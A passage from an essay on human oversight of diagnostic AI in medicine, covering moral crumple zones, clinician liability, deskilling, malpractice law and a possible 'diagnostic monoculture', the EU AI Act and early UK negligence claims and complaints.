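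Other critics worry more about the person doing the checking. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and found that people may wrongly blame someone who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, as EPIC summarises it, the nearest human operator takes the blame and the technology is protected. The co-pilots of Air France 447 come close to this, since they had to fly by hand in conditions nobody had trained them for.

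*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) makes the same complaint about medicine, arguing that responsibility for AI safety is shifting from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid ultrasound, but the AI marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means reassuring the patient and writing down a justification, and the patient could be harmed if the AI is right. The doctor therefore has a personal reason to order the biopsy, whatever the scan shows.

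Loss of skill makes the unfairness worse. If a hospital introduces AI, increases each doctor's caseload and leaves no time to practise without AI, its doctors may become less able to catch errors while remaining just as responsible for them. Article 26 offers them some protection because it requires the hospital to ensure that they have competence, training and support. A doctor accused of missing an AI's error could ask what the hospital had done to maintain the skill it relied on.

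### Accountability without better accuracy

Supporters of human oversight can reply that it provides accountability as well as accuracy. A patient whose cancer was missed may want an explanation, compensation and some assurance that it will not happen to others. A doctor has to answer questions and give reasons, and may face a regulator who can end their career. According to Sánchez, an identified, licensed person is accountable for a doctor's own reasoning, while accountability for AI is spread among developers, hospitals and users. Those parties can then blame one another when a diagnosis is missed.

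This is a good argument for naming someone responsible, but a weaker one for having that person approve every diagnosis. If checking adds more errors than it removes, as it did in some trials with language models, some patients get a wrong diagnosis so that others have someone to hold responsible. Few patients would agree to that if a hospital explained it to them. A clinician who could not have spotted the error also can't explain much beyond having trusted the machine.

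It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they control. A senior doctor could answer for the decision to use a particular system, for monitoring its results and for switching it off. The maker could answer for the system's errors, as the maker of IDx-DR has agreed to do. The AI Act seems to allow this arrangement if the overseers have real authority. This division of responsibility would need some clinicians who can diagnose without AI to re-read samples of cases, but not every clinician would have to keep that ability.

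In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Robert Wachter doubts that primary care can be repaired if a person has to oversee everything. He asks why someone should need a doctor for a urinary infection that an AI can diagnose correctly. A patient who waits a month for an accountable doctor may be worse off than one who uses an AI right away.

### How malpractice law could wear away expertise

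In most countries, a doctor is negligent if their care falls below the standard expected of the profession. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, a 2019 article on American law, argued that this rule could eventually make diagnosis worse:

1. AI becomes demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosis in some specialty.
2. Courts then regard hospitals and doctors who do not use it as negligent. A doctor who overrides it also takes a serious legal risk, so hospitals leave more and more of the work to the AI.
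3. Demand for specialists falls, and fewer people train.
4. Most of the diagnoses in medical records now come from AI. Its mistakes become hard to notice, and developers lack the expert data they need to build better systems, especially when new kinds of scanner or sensor appear.

Froomkin and colleagues call the result a "diagnostic monoculture". If the AI always gives the same wrong diagnosis for a set of symptoms, and doctors always act on it, there will be no record of what would have happened with the right one. The problem gets worse if AI also chooses the treatment, because patients with similar symptoms will all get similar care, leaving little to compare.

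They propose changing the legal standard of care to require meaningful participation by a doctor. They accept that this would be expensive and that the doctor might sometimes overrule a correct diagnosis. Patients today would take on some risk to keep diagnosis reliable for later patients. They also consider taxing AI to pay for a corps of expert radiologists. This would put fewer patients at risk, and it resembles the way England concentrated its cervical-slide readers in a few laboratories.

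### What has happened since 2019

AI has made much progress towards meeting the first condition. Language models now outperform doctors on written cases, and the best image-reading systems match or exceed individual readers on stored scans. But few studies have tested whether AI alone does better than doctors with patients in ordinary care, and a court would probably want that evidence.

Liability has not yet pushed doctors towards AI as the argument predicts. Sánchez describes the law as in transition, because using AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. Meanwhile, a doctor could be liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one.

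This uncertainty can discourage use. In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 American physicians a mock-up of an AI tool that recommended drugs and doses. The physicians saw uses for it with their patients and colleagues, but doubts about their legal position would have led them to avoid its advice. These few, hypothetical interviews do not refute the argument about liability, which applies only once an AI is clearly superior. Doctors' use of AI at work has grown quickly anyway, which suggests that convenience affects use more than the courts do. Froomkin and colleagues themselves expected that low prices could have much the same effect as liability.

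Official recommendations have also slowed the process. The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend AI for breast screening, so a hospital that doesn't use it there is hard to portray as negligent. If the committee began recommending AI, hospitals would lose that protection and might adopt it very quickly. The AI Act could add to the pressure on individual doctors, because the logs it requires may help a patient's lawyer show that the AI flagged a tumour and the doctor dismissed it.

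Demand for specialists has so far shown little sign of the predicted fall. Froomkin and colleagues thought that demand for radiologists could shrink to nearly nothing in the long run, and that students who care about salary would avoid the field, but radiologists are in short supply. English cervical screening did lose staff before the HPV test replaced most of their work, but neither AI nor the law caused those losses.

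The shortage of expert data is the hardest step to test, and nobody seems to have measured it. It would matter most for diagnoses that only a clinician's judgement can confirm. Suppose an AI mistakes arteritis for migraine in 200 of 1,000 patients. If doctors correct 40% of these errors, 120 wrong diagnoses will remain in the records, but 160 will remain if deskilled doctors correct only 20%. A new AI trained on the records with more errors would learn the mistake more thoroughly, unless somebody added the cases in which patients later lost their sight.

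The EU's AI Act addresses this loop. Makers of systems that keep learning after sale must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into those systems. They must also examine their training data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. These rules should help, but they do not oblige anyone to keep making diagnoses independently of AI, and without those diagnoses makers have no independent expert opinions against which to correct their records.

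### The first claims and complaints

*Doctors cannot blame faulty AI tool for negligence, legal experts warn* (Pye, 2026) reports that British doctors remain liable for harm caused by an AI's errors, even if the AI malfunctions. According to Sánchez, Sokol wrote in the *BMJ* in September 2026 that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Such claims do not establish that the AI was wrong or that anyone was negligent. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, and to have a reason for accepting it beyond the fact that the AI made it, which will be difficult for a doctor who has lost the relevant skill.

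Complaints to regulators are still rare. HSJ, a British health-service magazine, reports that the General Medical Council received eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. The council closed six of the 2025 complaints without investigating. The figures do not separate diagnosis from other uses, such as writing notes.

eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports the Medical Protection Society's argument that doctors should not automatically be liable when someone else's tool contributes to harm. The society defends doctors against claims, so it has a stake in the question. NHS Resolution is drafting guidance on the subject, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors.

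According to Wachter's account to Health Populi, Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, asked whether it is fair to make the physician the safeguard when an AI seems human and has been right the last 20 times. When it then goes wrong, the physician is "the one who's holding the bag". Twenty correct answers in a row are weak evidence of reliability, since an AI that is wrong one time in ten would produce them about 12% of the time. But they are probably enough to make a busy doctor stop looking closely, and a jury that knows the outcome may find this hard to appreciate.

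In November 2026 the Danish Council on Ethics, an official advisory body, warned that growing use of AI could weaken doctors' skills and endanger patients. Its chair, Christine Nellemann, compared AI to calculators and mobile phones, which made people worse at mental arithmetic and at remembering telephone numbers. *Ekspert frygter kunstig intelligens* (Christensen, 2026) supports the warning with the Polish colonoscopy study but does not mention the Norwegian trial that found no loss. Nellemann wants doctors to know their field thoroughly so they can take over when the technology fails.
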